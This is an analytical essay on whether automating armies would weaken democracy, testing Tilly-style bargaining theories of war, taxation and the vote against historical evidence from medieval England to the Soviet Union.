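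The post mentions another common explanation of democracy, that elections let rivals change the government without a civil war. Automation does not obviously weaken this explanation, because a state without riflemen would still need a way to settle who commanded the machines.

Among several objections in the comments, one reader pointed out that longbowmen, pikemen and guns were challenging cavalry from about 1200, convincingly by about 1500, and asked why democracy had not followed. Tilly's period of brokerage suggests an answer. Rulers mostly hired their infantry, so their own subjects could not withhold it and had little to bargain with.

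Another comment is a stronger objection because it disputes who won the rights. This reader argues that liberty came when the most effective fighters were well trained, too numerous for a ruler to please without a vote, and wealthy and educated enough to organize, and that it never came from armies of untrained, interchangeable peasants. In Athens, the heavy infantry were also the voters. Where chariots decided battles, a small elite could keep power because nobody else could build them. Another commenter added the skilled rowers of the trireme, the Athenian warship, who mostly came from the middle and lower classes.

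If this is right, the second condition depends on whether soldiers can be replaced as well as whether they can refuse. A ruler can withstand the desertion of a thousand conscripts if he can call up another thousand, but he cannot replace a thousand trained rowers that way. The size of an army would then be a poor guide to its members' bargaining power, and an army could shrink greatly without anyone losing rights, as long as the remaining members were hard to replace. A partly automated army might create a new group with leverage. The commenter imagines two futures. In one, middle-class engineers who fly drones decide battles, and states have to win the loyalty of a large class of capable young people. In the other, the decisive weapon is an AI model worth billions of dollars, and states organize themselves around at most a few hundred technology leaders and some thousands of engineers, while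 monitoring and manipulating everyone else.

The Athenian examples are brief, and they do not isolate the effect of skill, since rowers were numerous as well as trained. Revolutionary France fits the objection poorly, because the government gave poor men the vote in 1792, when it needed large numbers of soldiers and could not be choosy about their training. But these men soon lost the vote, so perhaps replaceable soldiers can win rights in an emergency but find them hard to keep.

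Even if the objection is right, it offers most people little comfort, because rights won by drone pilots and AI engineers would not necessarily extend to anyone else. According to the post, only 10 to 20 percent of Athens's residents were citizens, and these pilots and engineers would probably be a much smaller share of a modern population.

### Soldiers, taxpayers and consent

These arguments combine three claims, and each could be true without the others:

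- **Automation removes the need for soldiers.** Hibbard and Severini rely mainly on this claim, and it is the military part of von Knebel's case. It requires machines that can fight, hold ground and keep themselves supplied. If only this claim is true, conscripts lose their leverage but taxpayers keep theirs, and Tilly gave domestic taxation a larger place than recruitment among the supports of democracy.
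- **Automation removes the need for taxpayers.** This is the main concern of Drago and Laine, and one of the three dependencies in Kulveit and colleagues. It requires machines to produce most of a country's income, which is a much larger change than an army of drones. The government would still have to collect from whoever owned the machines, and those owners could bargain as merchants once did.
- **Automation removes the need for consent at home.** Consent here means that people obey the law, turn up for work and do not rebel, whether or not they like the government. The claim requires machines that can police a population and keep the country running through its strikes and riots. One commenter under *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* denies that any number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population, unless their owner was willing to kill or displace the people who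 lived there.

In a country with an automated army and an ordinary economy, the first claim would be true but the second would not. A country with automated factories might still call up soldiers if a long war destroyed machines faster than it could build them. Rights would be most at risk if the third claim were true, because a ruler who could easily compel obedience would not have to bargain for soldiers or taxes even if he still needed both.

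## Whether war pressure produced representation or absolute rule

The case against automated armies depends on the claim that war used to help ordinary people, because a ruler with dangerous neighbors had to ask his subjects for men and money. But such a ruler also had good reason to keep a standing army, which could collect taxes from people who never agreed to them. If war pressure mostly led to taxation by force, a ruler who needed less from his subjects might leave them no worse off, and perhaps freer. Rivalry, the first of the five conditions, therefore needs its own test.

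### Three paths

Tilly's 1990 book distinguishes three paths of state building, according to the resources available to rulers. On the coercion-intensive path, which Russia and Brandenburg-Prussia followed, money was scarce. Rulers forced peasants to supply men and goods, usually with the landlords' help, and built large administrations to do it. On the capital-intensive path, which Genoa and the Dutch Republic followed, rulers made deals with merchants, who paid for the wars and kept a large say in government. On the path of capitalized coercion, which England and France followed, rulers had to deal with both landlords and merchants.

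Tilly could therefore accept that war pressure strengthened serfdom in one country and town government in another. But the mix of capital and coercion cannot by itself explain the difference between England and France. They followed the same path in his scheme and fought each other repeatedly, yet by 1700 the English Parliament controlled public spending, while no French king had called the Estates-General, the national assembly, since 1614.

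### Prussia beside England and the Dutch Republic

In 1653 Frederick William, the elector of Brandenburg, wanted money for a standing army. Foreign troops had overrun his lands in the Thirty Years' War. The estates, an assembly dominated by landed nobles, granted him 530,000 thalers in taxes over six years. In return he confirmed the nobles' privileges, including their authority over the peasants on their land, many of whom were serfs. He never called another full assembly of the estates, and he kept collecting the tax after the six years ended.

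This was a bargain in Tilly's sense, and the nobles won a real concession, though much of it was power over the peasants. They paid most of the tax, later supplied many of the recruits, and were bound more firmly into serfdom.

England taxed about as heavily as Prussia, and the Dutch Republic more heavily, though both had very different politics from Prussia's. Karaman and Pamuk, in *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe*, measured central tax revenue per head in days of an unskilled worker's wages. In the second half of the eighteenth century, Prussia collected 13.8 days' worth a year and England 13.7. The Dutch Republic, where town merchants had most of the power, collected more than 20. Poland-Lithuania, whose nobles used a strong assembly to keep the central government weak, collected less than 5, and its neighbors eventually divided it up.

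| State | Economy | Regime | Days' wages per head, late 18th century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia | Rural | Authoritarian | 13.8 |
| England | Urban | Representative | 13.7 |
| Dutch Republic | Urban | Representative | Over 20 |
| Poland-Lithuania | Rural | Representative | Under 5 |

Prussia and England had equally strong treasuries, but their taxpayers had different rights, so the amount a state extracted is a poor guide to those rights.

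### Armies that broke constitutions

The German historian Otto Hintze argued in a 1906 lecture that the kind of armed force a country needed shaped its constitution. A state with long land frontiers needed a standing army, which its king could also use against his own subjects. England could rely mainly on its navy, which was little use for collecting taxes inland. The argument explains Prussia and England well, but it explains the Dutch less well, because they kept large armies in the field against Spain for most of eighty years and still governed themselves through assemblies.

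Brian Downing's *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992) explains the Dutch case better. He argues that much of medieval Europe had the beginnings of constitutional government, such as estates and chartered towns. In his account, heavy mobilization at home then destroyed these institutions, because a ruler who had to raise an army quickly in a poor country broke any assembly that stood in his way. Countries with rich trade, foreign allies, conquered land to live off or good natural defenses could fight without breaking their assemblies.

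Sweden gives Downing some support. Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) point out in *War Did Make States* that Sweden took so much from occupied German territory during the Thirty Years' War that it hardly needed to raise taxes at home. Its assembly kept a veto over taxes until 1680.

Hintze and Downing disagree about how armies threaten constitutions, and the difference matters for automation. If Downing is right that raising the army does the damage, a force of machines that required little from the population might spare a constitution, as Dutch trade did. If Hintze is right that the danger is a force the ruler can use at home, an automated army could be such a force. Both arguments fit Prussia, which raised a large army from a poor population and could then use it to enforce taxes.

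Ancient China is a more extreme case than Prussia. In the fourth century BC, Qin was one of several warring Chinese states. Its reformers registered households, made neighbors answerable for each other's crimes, conscripted the men, and gave land and rank to those who fought well. Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC. Hui, who applied Tilly's ideas to this period, argues that these states' rulers made concessions to their peasants, including land and some legal protection. In her account, the rulers needed soldiers and farmers, who could move to a rival state. After unification there was no rival to move to, and the emperor withdrew much of what earlier rulers had given.

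The Qin case therefore supports the claim that rivalry is a condition for concessions, but not the claim that it leads to representation. Qin had mass conscription two thousand years before revolutionary France, but its conscripts never got an assembly that could hold the ruler to his promises. They could still rebel, and the dynasty fell within fifteen years of unification, after a revolt that began among conscripts whom heavy rain had delayed on their way to a garrison.

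### Strong kings before parliaments

Reversing the usual order of events, Boucoyannis (2015) argues in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* that parliaments took root where the crown was already strong enough to make powerful people attend and pay, and that representation began as a duty. English kings ordered counties and towns to send men with full power to commit their communities. This device came from Roman law, where an agent with such powers could bind his client in court. A town whose representative had agreed to a tax could not later claim that it had not been consulted.

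The communities had to pay their representatives' expenses, and in the early decades few men served twice. Reelection became more common from the 1310s, as Parliament gained influence over the king. By the early 1400s seats were attractive enough that England needed laws to stop nonresidents from taking over those of counties and towns.

Magna Carta, the charter that rebel barons forced on King John in 1215, is the standard example of a ruler who lost a war and had to trade rights for money. Boucoyannis points out that John had spent nearly two decades raising money and, after inflation, had raised more than six times what his predecessor had raised over thirty years. Only two of the charter's 63 articles dealt with taxation, and later versions left both out. Kings broke the other articles so often that by 1400 Parliament had asked them to reconfirm the charter forty times. She concludes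 that the Commons were exchanging taxes for promises that kings then broke.

French assemblies often bargained harder. Deputies arrived without full powers and said they had to consult their towns. They questioned whether a war was necessary, demanded that a tax end with the fighting, and sometimes received a refund when the threatened war never came. In 1355 the Estates offered money for defense in return for regular meetings, control over taxes and spending, and heavier taxes on nobles than on rich commoners. The agreement collapsed because the nobles did not comply.

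Boucoyannis thinks the nobles' low taxes explain much of why some assemblies lost power to kings. Nobles who paid little tax had little reason to defend the assembly that voted on it, and towns could not resist the king for long without the nobles' support. Brandenburg seems to fit this explanation, since its nobles passed most of the tax burden to their peasants and let their assembly lapse.

Her evidence weakens the idea that parliaments came from royal weakness, but it does less damage to Tilly's broader mechanism, in which heavy extraction also comes before resistance. She accepts that once parliaments existed, bargaining may have helped them survive and extend rights to more people. A promise that a king had to renew forty times was not a secure right, but each renewal gave Parliament another chance to state its terms. The condition of withholding does need revising, because people who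 could each escape a tax separately, by privilege or by staying at home, had less reason to build a common institution than people who could not escape it.

### War, revenue and territory

The statistical work on whether war built states mostly measures revenue or land. Karaman and Pamuk compared nine great powers and Venice, decade by decade, from 1500 to 1799 to find what raised tax revenue relative to wages. They controlled for fixed differences between countries and for trends common to all of Europe. War pressure, which they measured from casualties relative to population and the distance between capitals, raised revenue. Urbanization did too, and each extra percentage point of the population living in towns was associated with about 8.5 percent more revenue relative to wages.

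Karaman and Pamuk found that, under war pressure, representative governments raised more money than authoritarian ones in urban economies and less in rural ones. Having an active parliament made no clear difference by itself. They also found no support for a hypothesis they drew from Downing, that representative governments raised less money than authoritarian ones under heavy war pressure.

They suggest that rural landlords needed armed control of their peasants and did not want to give that control to a king, whereas merchants often profited from wars over trade and colonies. Merchants' wealth was also harder to find and seize than land, which gave rulers more reason to seek their consent. This argument resembles Tilly's three paths, but the statistical support is fairly weak. The result was significant at the lenient 10 percent level in five of six main versions of the analysis, and the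 dataset had at most 179 observations.

Karaman and Pamuk treat parliaments as a possible cause of revenue, so their results cannot show whether war created parliaments. They also measure parliaments by whether an assembly existed and how active it was, and these measures change little for England between the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, although Parliament's power over the crown changed a great deal.

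Even the claim that war produced large states is contested. Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, mapped European states from 1100 to 1790, counting as a state any unit that could tax, had its own executive and was not under foreign occupation. Average size rose from about 33,000 square kilometers in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, but a few very large states account for this. The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometers in 1100 to about 290 in 1790. Small states were also more likely to survive than large ones, and the spread of cannon and bigger armies did not change that. Abramson attributes the small states to the growth of towns, which could afford to hire soldiers and defend their independence.

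Cederman and colleagues replied by matching Abramson's borders to 346 interstate wars between 1490 and 1790. They found that the chance of two randomly chosen places in Europe belonging to the same state rose from 9 to 23 percent. Prussia grew mostly through war from the middle of the seventeenth century, capturing the rich province of Silesia, while France gained slightly more land peacefully than by fighting. Small states were more likely than large ones to disappear in wartime, but large states were more likely to disappear in peacetime, partly because royal marriages merged them.

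The two studies conflict less than their conclusions appear to. Most states stayed tiny, while a few that fought often took over a growing share of the territory. Neither study measures how a change of ruler affected people's rights, such as those of farmers in Silesia when it passed from Austria to Prussia.

### What war did to assemblies

Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2025), in *Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation during Europe's Military Revolution*, tracked what happened to parliaments in 101 territories of nine western European monarchies between 1500 and 1800. When each territory entered the data, it had an assembly that could veto taxes and a monarch who controlled spending. Assemblies were reluctant to grant money that the monarch could spend freely. This deadlock became more dangerous as wars became more expensive, and it could be broken if either the monarch took over taxation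 or the assembly took over spending.

By 1789, power had shifted to the king in more than half of the territories and to the assembly in 10 percent. The rest, mostly on the edges of their monarchies, still divided power between king and assembly. In any given year, a territory whose monarch had been at war throughout the previous decade was 3.6 percentage points more likely to face a major attempt to cut its assembly's tax powers than one whose monarch had been at peace. If the risk in the peaceful territory were zero, the warring one would have a 31 percent chance of facing such an attempt over ten years.

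These attempts include failures that set off a major tax revolt, so the 31 percent is not the chance of losing a parliament. France and Spain supply about four-fifths of the territories, and a different mix of countries might have produced different shares. Still, the results are strong evidence against any general rule that war pressure protects representation. Cox and colleagues think kings usually won because a king could act alone and deal with his territories one at a time, while the defenders of an assembly had to organize.

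The Dutch provinces won control of spending by revolting against Spain, and the English Parliament gained it after the revolution of 1688–89, with Ireland and Scotland following. None of these assemblies was simply granted control in return for war taxes. War still mattered in England, because the new king, William III, needed Parliament's money to fight France. Elsewhere, all but one of the absolute monarchies in the study let towns or provincial assemblies control part of the revenue in return for wartime loans.

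The best statistical evidence for Tilly's side comes from German towns. *Wars, Taxation, and Representation* (Becker, Ferrara and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,340 towns in every decade from 1290 to 1710. Dortmund paid heavily for a siege in 1388–89, and its council imposed exceptional wealth taxes in 1393, 1395 and 1396. The citizens revolted, and in 1400 they gained six representatives on the council. The town kept its higher taxes after the emergency and spent some of the money on a new church tower.

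Towns that fought might differ from peaceful ones in many ways, so Becker and colleagues used a chance cause of war, the sex of the leading local noble's firstborn child. A daughter often led to a war over the succession. One additional war made citizens 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to elect their council and guilds 13 points more likely to have seats, and it added about two members to the council. The effects lasted at least a generation. The method assumes that a firstborn daughter affected town councils only through conflict. A noble with a disputed succession might have courted the towns even if nobody attacked, although Becker and colleagues would count that as another effect of an external or internal threat to the ruler.

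War could therefore strengthen a town council while weakening the parliament of a larger territory. In *A Theory of External Wars and European Parliaments*, Kenkel and Paine (2023) also treat both outcomes as possible. A king may grant parliamentary rights in exchange for war revenue, but war may also strengthen him against the elites or break up his state.

### Resisting or leaving

Tilly's defenders can argue that war produces rights only where the people who hold resources can resist or leave. The evidence partly supports this. Dortmund's citizens lived close together and could riot outside the council chamber, and merchants could move their money. Brandenburg's peasants had neither advantage. This argument also explains why the Dutch could pay such high taxes and keep their assemblies.

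It explains France and Castile less well, where towns and nobles often resisted and still lost their national assemblies. Local resistance sometimes won them a local privilege, but they seldom acted together long enough to control the whole government. So the second condition should require that people can withhold resources collectively.

The argument also risks becoming circular. If we infer people's ability to resist from whether they won or lost rights, no case could count against Tilly. A fair test would measure that ability beforehand and then check whether war produced rights only where it was high. Karaman and Pamuk come closest with their figures on towns, but they test the effect on revenue rather than on rights. Cox and colleagues control for urbanization but don't report whether war did less harm to assemblies in more urban places.

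If the defense is right, automated armies would threaten some people's bargaining power much more than others'. The Prussian state needed its serfs badly, but they had little bargaining power to lose because they could seldom refuse or leave. Replacing them with machines might even have spared them some taxes and military service. The guilds of a town like Dortmund would have had more to lose, at least if the machines had also ended their rulers' need for the town's money.

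## Whether mass armies brought the vote

The guilds of Dortmund won their council seats after the town had paid for a war. Most Europeans belonged to no guild and had little money, and they were often most useful to a ruler at war as soldiers. Lasting voting rights for ordinary men came mostly between the 1840s and the 1940s, when states were also learning to conscript millions of soldiers. Many scholars have concluded that these mass armies helped to bring the vote. If they are right, conscripts had leverage because they could withhold their service, and an army that deserts or fights half-heartedly tends to lose.

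### How large the armies were

Stanislav Andreski, a Polish-born sociologist, gave this idea its best-known form in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). He used the term "military participation ratio" for the share of a population that serves in the armed forces. He argued that a high ratio tends to narrow the gap between the top and bottom of a society, because rulers need the cooperation of many people, and that privileges grow where a few specialists can do the fighting. His theory concerns inequality in general, so it would also fit a ruler who rewarded soldiers with land or pensions but never held an election.

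Tilly's 1990 book gives troops as a percentage of the national population for several countries:

| | 1500 | 1600 | 1700 | 1850 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| England and Wales | 1.0 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Sweden | no figure | 1.5 | 7.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

By this measure, military service peaked around 1700, long before most soldiers could vote. Sweden had the largest army for its size, and its king had recently freed himself from his assembly's control.

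Tilly cautioned that the early armies included many foreign mercenaries, so the share of Swedes or Englishmen who served was lower than the table suggests. The English figure for 1700 looks doubtful for another reason. Tilly gives England 292,000 soldiers in that year, but *Approximate Size of European Armies, 1475-1705*, a table drawn from the historian Geoffrey Parker, gives it 87,000 in 1705. With Parker's number, the English share would be about 1.6 percent. (The two sources agree on 400,000 for France and 100,000 for Sweden.)

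Tilly's columns also jump from 1850 to 1980 and miss both world wars, when mass armies were at their largest.

### Railways and missiles

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) compare the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, using only the years in which these powers were at war. The average army grew from about 95,000 men in the seventeenth century to 482,000 in the nineteenth, but populations grew too, and the average share of the population in uniform stayed between 1.6 and 1.8 percent. In the twentieth century the average army reached 2.8 million and the share doubled to 3.4 percent. France put more than 15 percent of its people under arms in the world wars.

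Onorato and colleagues explain the jump mainly by transport. Soldiers can walk to a battle, but their food and ammunition have to be carried. Before railways, a large army took much of its food from the surrounding country and soon used it up. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they stayed put. France made the first major military use of railways in its Italian campaign of 1859. From that year on, great powers at war had armies about 2 million men larger on average than before, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, roughly when cruise missiles became practical, armies were 1.2 million men smaller and the share fell by 2 percentage points. Onorato and colleagues found no measurable change after 1789.

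The evidence that railways enlarged armies is much stronger than the evidence that cruise missiles shrank them. Each additional thousand kilometers of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, and the link mostly held when Onorato and colleagues left out both world wars. The link between cruise missiles and smaller armies disappeared in that test. Great powers have also fought few wars since 1970, and nuclear weapons fit the decline in army size about as well as cruise missiles do. But from the late 1970s, Soviet planners did fear that American precision weapons would ruin their plan to push a mass army quickly westward across Europe.

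Even for France, the evidence that the Revolution was a turning point in army size is surprisingly weak. The French army reached 732,000 men in 1794, about twice its 1747 peak, but the share of the population in uniform rose by only 60 percent, to 2.7 percent, and fell to 1.4 percent within three years. Napoleon raised 800,000 men in 1812, and the French army of 1918 was more than six times as large.

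This conflicts with Tilly, who dated the rise of national mass armies to about 1700–1850 and gave revolutionary France a leading part in it. Onorato and colleagues also point out that most European states let richer men avoid service until late in the nineteenth century. Austria made conscription universal in 1868, Russia in 1874, and France, apart from the brief levy of 1793–94, only in 1905. The main exception was Prussia, which did so in 1813, but even there many well-off men avoided service.

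Some of this evidence is compatible with Tilly's account. He was interested in where rulers found their soldiers as well as how many they had, and an army can become national without growing. Onorato and colleagues could not separate foreign from domestic troops throughout their dataset, so their figures might not show a shift from hired foreigners to conscripted Frenchmen or Prussians. In several battles late in the Thirty Years' War, more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command were foreign.

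If military participation hardly changed between 1600 and 1850, Andreski's ratio cannot explain much of what happened to rights in those years, including the vote of 1792, though it might explain the reforms that followed the railways. If technology determined how many soldiers a state could use, a later technology could make most of them unnecessary without anyone agreeing to new terms.

### A promise that soldiers could believe

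A ruler who badly needs soldiers could offer them money or land and keep his power. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni 2008) uses a formal model to explain why an elite might offer the vote instead.

In their model, a rich elite governs and a poorer majority fights. The country wins a war only if enough soldiers make an effort, which is dangerous and unpleasant, and the elite cannot reliably tell who is trying. The elite therefore has to make victory worth something to the soldiers, for example by promising to tax the rich afterward and share the proceeds.

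Soldiers will fight hard only if they believe the elite will keep its promise to pay them after the war. If the elite breaks its promise, they can refuse to make an effort in the next war. That threat is effective just after a war, when another is fairly likely, but weakens during a long peace. The elite would then rather keep its money, and soldiers who foresee this will not fight hard now. The vote makes the promise credible by giving the poorer majority control over taxes. The elite grants the vote soon after the war, while it still fears another, and cannot stop the payments later.

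In a simplified version with invented numbers, the elite looks only one year ahead. Sharing income would cost it 20 a year, while granting the vote would cost 40 because voters would tax the elite more heavily. The chance of war in the coming year is 50 percent just after a war and 10 percent in settled peace.

| Elite's loss if soldiers do not fight | Expected loss just after a war | Expected loss in settled peace | What the elite does |
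|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 30 | Shares income and keeps power |
| 100 | 50 | 10 | Grants the vote |
| 30 | 15 | 3 | Concedes nothing |

If the elite would lose 300 in a defeat, it has reason to go on paying 20 even in settled peace, so soldiers believe the promise of payment and the elite can keep power. If it would lose 100, soldiers know the payments would stop, and they hold out for the vote. If it would lose only 30, the elite would rather risk defeat. Democracy is therefore most likely when the threat from abroad is moderate. Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Prussia and later Germany developed a welfare state without becoming democratic.

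One argument for the theory is that many countries adopted universal suffrage during or just after a world war. But the evidence is less persuasive than it looks because those countries include Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands and Sweden, which all stayed neutral in the First World War. Their governments had conscripts and feared invasion, which the model could count as a threat, but they did not have to ask those men to fight.

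Fear of revolution may explain such cases better. Aidt and Jensen studied suffrage reform in Europe from 1820 to 1938 and measured the threat of revolution by upheavals in neighboring countries. They found strong evidence that this threat led elites to extend the vote, and some evidence that war did too. Sweden's government agreed to universal suffrage in the last weeks of 1918, just after revolution broke out in Germany.

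If machines take over part of the fighting in the model, the elite loses less when soldiers make no effort. A country that would have granted the vote when that loss was 100 might concede nothing if it fell to 30. But in a country that starts at 300, the loss could fall to 100 first. The elite's promise to share income would then no longer be believable in peacetime, and the soldiers it still needed would demand the vote. A partly automated army could therefore bring democracy to an autocracy that had previously bought its soldiers' loyalty with welfare. This seems unlikely in practice, because the model assumes that the whole poorer majority serves in the army, and a partly automated army might call up only a small fraction of it.

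The model is less informative about countries where people already vote, because it assumes that the vote, once granted, is permanent. Its argument depends on that assumption, since the vote is better than a promise only if it is harder for the elite to take back. If automated police made it easy to cancel elections, conscripts would have little reason to trust the vote either, and the bargain could fail even while the state still needed many soldiers.

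### Schools and clinics for conscripts

Soldiers may find their country worth defending even without a say in government. *Nation-Building, Nationalism, and Wars* (Alesina, Reich and Riboni, 2020) models an elite that stays in power throughout and can keep its tax revenue, pay soldiers if they win, or provide public goods such as roads, health services and schools.

Whether the elite motivates soldiers with pay or public goods depends on the size of the army. If a victory yields 1,000 to share, ten soldiers would get 100 each, but a thousand would get only 1 each, which gives them little reason to risk their lives. A clinic worth 5 to each user is still worth 5 to each of a thousand soldiers, assuming it doesn't get crowded. So once the army is large enough, the elite can motivate soldiers more cheaply with public goods than with pay.

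Soldiers will fight for these goods only if defeat would take them away. Schools that teach in the local language give people a reason to resist, but a road that the conqueror would maintain just as well does not. The elite therefore also has a reason to spread a common language and culture, since people who want the same things from a government will value the same public goods. Alesina and colleagues call this positive nation-building.

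A poor state, or one whose enemy provides better services, can instead teach its people to hate the enemy. Alesina and colleagues find that positive nation-building goes together with public goods, while hostile propaganda replaces them. An elite that relies on hatred can keep more of the revenue.

Changes in public spending fit the first half of this story. Alesina and colleagues cite figures that put defense, courts and police at about 60 percent of government spending in Europe in 1850–1870 and about 30 percent in 1920–1938. In 1917 the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, announced plans for public housing and better health services after the war. Alesina and colleagues also cite research which found that American counties and towns that had received more welfare spending in the 1930s supported the war effort more strongly in the 1940s. But governments had other reasons to build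 schools and clinics, such as industry's need for workers who could read, and the timing alone is not enough to separate these reasons from the need for soldiers.

In the model, the effects of a mass army reverse if the army shrinks. Suppose ten thousand technicians can do the work of a million conscripts. The elite can afford to pay them well and no longer needs clinics or a shared culture to motivate anyone else. It can keep more of the revenue. It also has less need for hateful propaganda, which would be a benefit, though a government might still find hatred useful at home.

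People would lose different things in the two models. In Alesina and colleagues' model, they lose public services but never had a say over the government, whereas in Ticchi and Vindigni's they lose their say. A democracy with an automated army would still have voters who wanted clinics, so the loss of services should be much smaller there, at least while votes still counted.

### Conscription and the vote since 1817

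*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) is the most direct test of whether conscription widened the vote. It distinguishes two reasons a government might give conscripted men the vote. The government might see the vote as a fair exchange for risking their lives, or it might fear what a large body of trained men could do to it. If the motive is fairness, men should gain the vote mostly during wars, when the risk is greatest. If it is fear, the government should also make other democratic reforms, and the changes should come mostly just after a war, when the soldiers come home.

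Ingesson and colleagues combined existing datasets on conscription, suffrage and wars from 1817 to about 2000. They dropped every year in which a country had already given all men the vote, which left 1,371 country-years (one country observed for one year). In these, countries extended the vote to poorer classes of men 47 times, from Portugal in 1834 to Brazil in 1985. They counted a conflict as a war if it caused at least a thousand battle deaths within twelve months.

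Countries were most likely to extend the male vote when they had conscription and were at war. Their chance of doing so in a given year was then 11.9 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for countries with conscription in peacetime and about 1.5 percent for countries without it, in war or peace. The difference between the last two is not statistically significant, so conscription by itself made no clear difference. For a country with conscription, the chance over four years adds up to about 40 percent at war and 9 percent at peace.

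The result held when Ingesson and colleagues controlled for income, urbanization, rural inequality, revenue from oil and minerals, and fixed differences between countries. As a check, they also looked at reforms that extended the vote only to women. Hardly any country conscripted women, so conscription should not have made these reforms more likely, and they found no sign that it did.

Some governments almost explicitly exchanged the vote for military service. In the 1860s, foreigners in the United States who formally declared that they intended to become citizens gained the vote and became liable for the draft. Canada's Military Voters Act of 1917, passed when the government needed conscripts and the public disliked conscription, gave the vote to everyone serving in the country's armed forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and soldiers under 21.

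The rest of the study gives much less support to the idea that mass armies made countries democratic. In 6,317 country-years under authoritarian governments, conscription did not make a transition to democracy more likely, even right after a war. It did not protect existing democracies from coups either. Argentina had conscription for most of the twentieth century, and its armed forces overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

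These findings probably deserve moderate confidence. Only some of the 47 extensions happened in wartime, so the 11.9 percent must be based on a small number of reforms. The main analysis also counts a reform made in the year after a war as a wartime reform. Ingesson and colleagues tried other ways of timing the effect, including one based on wars that had just ended, and got similar results. That strengthens the link between war and the vote, but makes it harder to tell whether governments extended the vote as a fair exchange for military service or because they feared the returning soldiers. Big wars also bring shortages, strikes and heavy taxes, any of which might push a government toward reform.

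Whether Germany supports the idea that mass armies brought the vote depends on what counts as a concession. Ingesson and colleagues treat it as a success for their theory, because all men could vote for the Reichstag, the national parliament, when Germany united in 1871 after the war with France. Ticchi and Vindigni treat Germany as a country that did not democratize. Both descriptions are fair, since men could vote but the emperor chose the chancellor and parliament could not remove him. The dates also fit only loosely with an exchange of military service for the vote. Most of the German states had already adopted the same suffrage for a joint parliament in 1867. Prussia had required military service since 1813, yet until 1918 it kept a voting system for its own parliament that favored the rich.

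### Whether rights made recruitment easier

Rights might also have helped states raise armies, as von Knebel argues. He cites *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), the published version of the study of thirteen great powers.

The working-paper version gives this claim only limited support. Onorato and colleagues controlled for democracy, which they defined as free elections, a government that answers to voters or a legislature, and a vote for at least half of adult men. After allowing for railways, income and other factors, democracies at war had 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points more of their population in uniform than other states, a sizable difference given the twentieth-century average of 3.4 percent. However, their armies were no larger in absolute numbers. In a wider sample of 60 countries since 1816, the difference in the share was about one percentage point and was statistically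 significant in only one of the two versions of the analysis.

The analysis also compares democracies with other states rather than tracking how recruitment changed when a government granted new rights. A large war might have produced both the democracy and the large army. The analysis also measures how many people served, not how willing they were. Von Knebel's claim is plausible, and Onorato and colleagues write that political rights seem to have helped states mobilize, but their main finding is about railways.

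Rights can also make conscription harder to introduce. Asal, Conrad and Toronto (2016) found that democracies were less likely than other states to use conscripts. They also found that former British colonies were much less likely to use them, and they trace this to a precedent against conscription that dates from the English Civil War and that Britain passed on to its colonies. If free people tend to refuse conscription, a simple count of countries will show many democracies with volunteer armies, even if conscription did help to bring the vote elsewhere.

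### Britain and the Soviet Union

Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, before it conscripted anyone for the First World War. These reforms left about 60 percent of adult men with the vote. Throughout this period, Britain relied on a powerful navy and a small volunteer army. The need for soldiers therefore cannot explain most of the growth of the British electorate, and the explanation would have to lie in riots, party competition and the demands of industrial workers.

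The last step fits the exchange of military service for the vote much better. Britain introduced conscription in 1916, after more than two million men had volunteered, and gave the vote to all men over 21 in 1918. Men who had served in the war could vote from the age of 19, and the same law took the vote from most conscientious objectors for five years. It also gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property qualification, which Ingesson and colleagues credit mainly to women's part in the war effort. Munitions workers, like soldiers, did work that the state needed and could withhold it.

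Ingesson and colleagues read the British case as support for their theory, since the vote spread slowly without conscription and became universal for men with it. But this explains only how the last 40 percent of men got the vote. A country could apparently extend the vote to more than half its men without a mass army.

The Soviet Union had a mass army and no free elections. It conscripted men throughout its existence, and more than 30 million people served in its armed forces during the Second World War. Its 1936 constitution gave every adult the vote, but each seat had only one approved candidate on the ballot, and voters had no real choice in a national election until 1989. In datasets that record only who may vote, the Soviet Union would count as having universal suffrage.

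Soviet soldiers were at least as necessary to their state in 1942 as British soldiers were in 1918, but they could not safely refuse to fight. Special units stood behind some divisions to stop men from retreating, and an order of 1941 threatened the families of those who surrendered. Defeat would also have meant living under a German occupation that was killing civilians by the million, so, in the terms of Alesina and colleagues, the government did not need to offer its soldiers much.

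Afterward, the Soviet government did roughly what Ticchi and Vindigni would expect of an elite that had kept its power. From 1948 it no longer provided the cash payments and free travel that had come with soldiers' medals. But it did so as the Cold War was beginning, when their model predicts that a frightened elite would keep its promises. Veterans could not punish the decision at the polls, and they had already gone home, so they were no longer an organized army.

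## Rulers who fought with hired soldiers, borrowed money or foreign arms

Unlike the Soviet Union, which had to raise its army from its own population, many earlier rulers could hire soldiers, often from abroad. A king who could buy 10,000 Swiss pikemen did not need 10,000 of his own peasants, which put him in much the same position as a government with an automated army. Later rulers borrowed money for their wars from foreigners, or got weapons and training from a more powerful state. These cases are the closest historical tests of the third condition, that the ruler has no cheaper outside source.

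### Armies under contract

In Tilly's period of brokerage, roughly 1400 to 1700, rulers usually hired their armies from captains under contract, as Italian cities had already begun to do. John Hawkwood, an English veteran of the Hundred Years' War, led a company of mercenaries in Italy and eventually worked mainly for Florence. In 1378 the city's wool workers, known as the Ciompi, rebelled and won guilds of their own and a share in the government. Within weeks the other guilds turned on the poorest of these workers. In 1382 the oligarchy took back control with Hawkwood's support and abolished the remaining new guilds. Florence later gave him citizenship, a pension and exemption from taxes.

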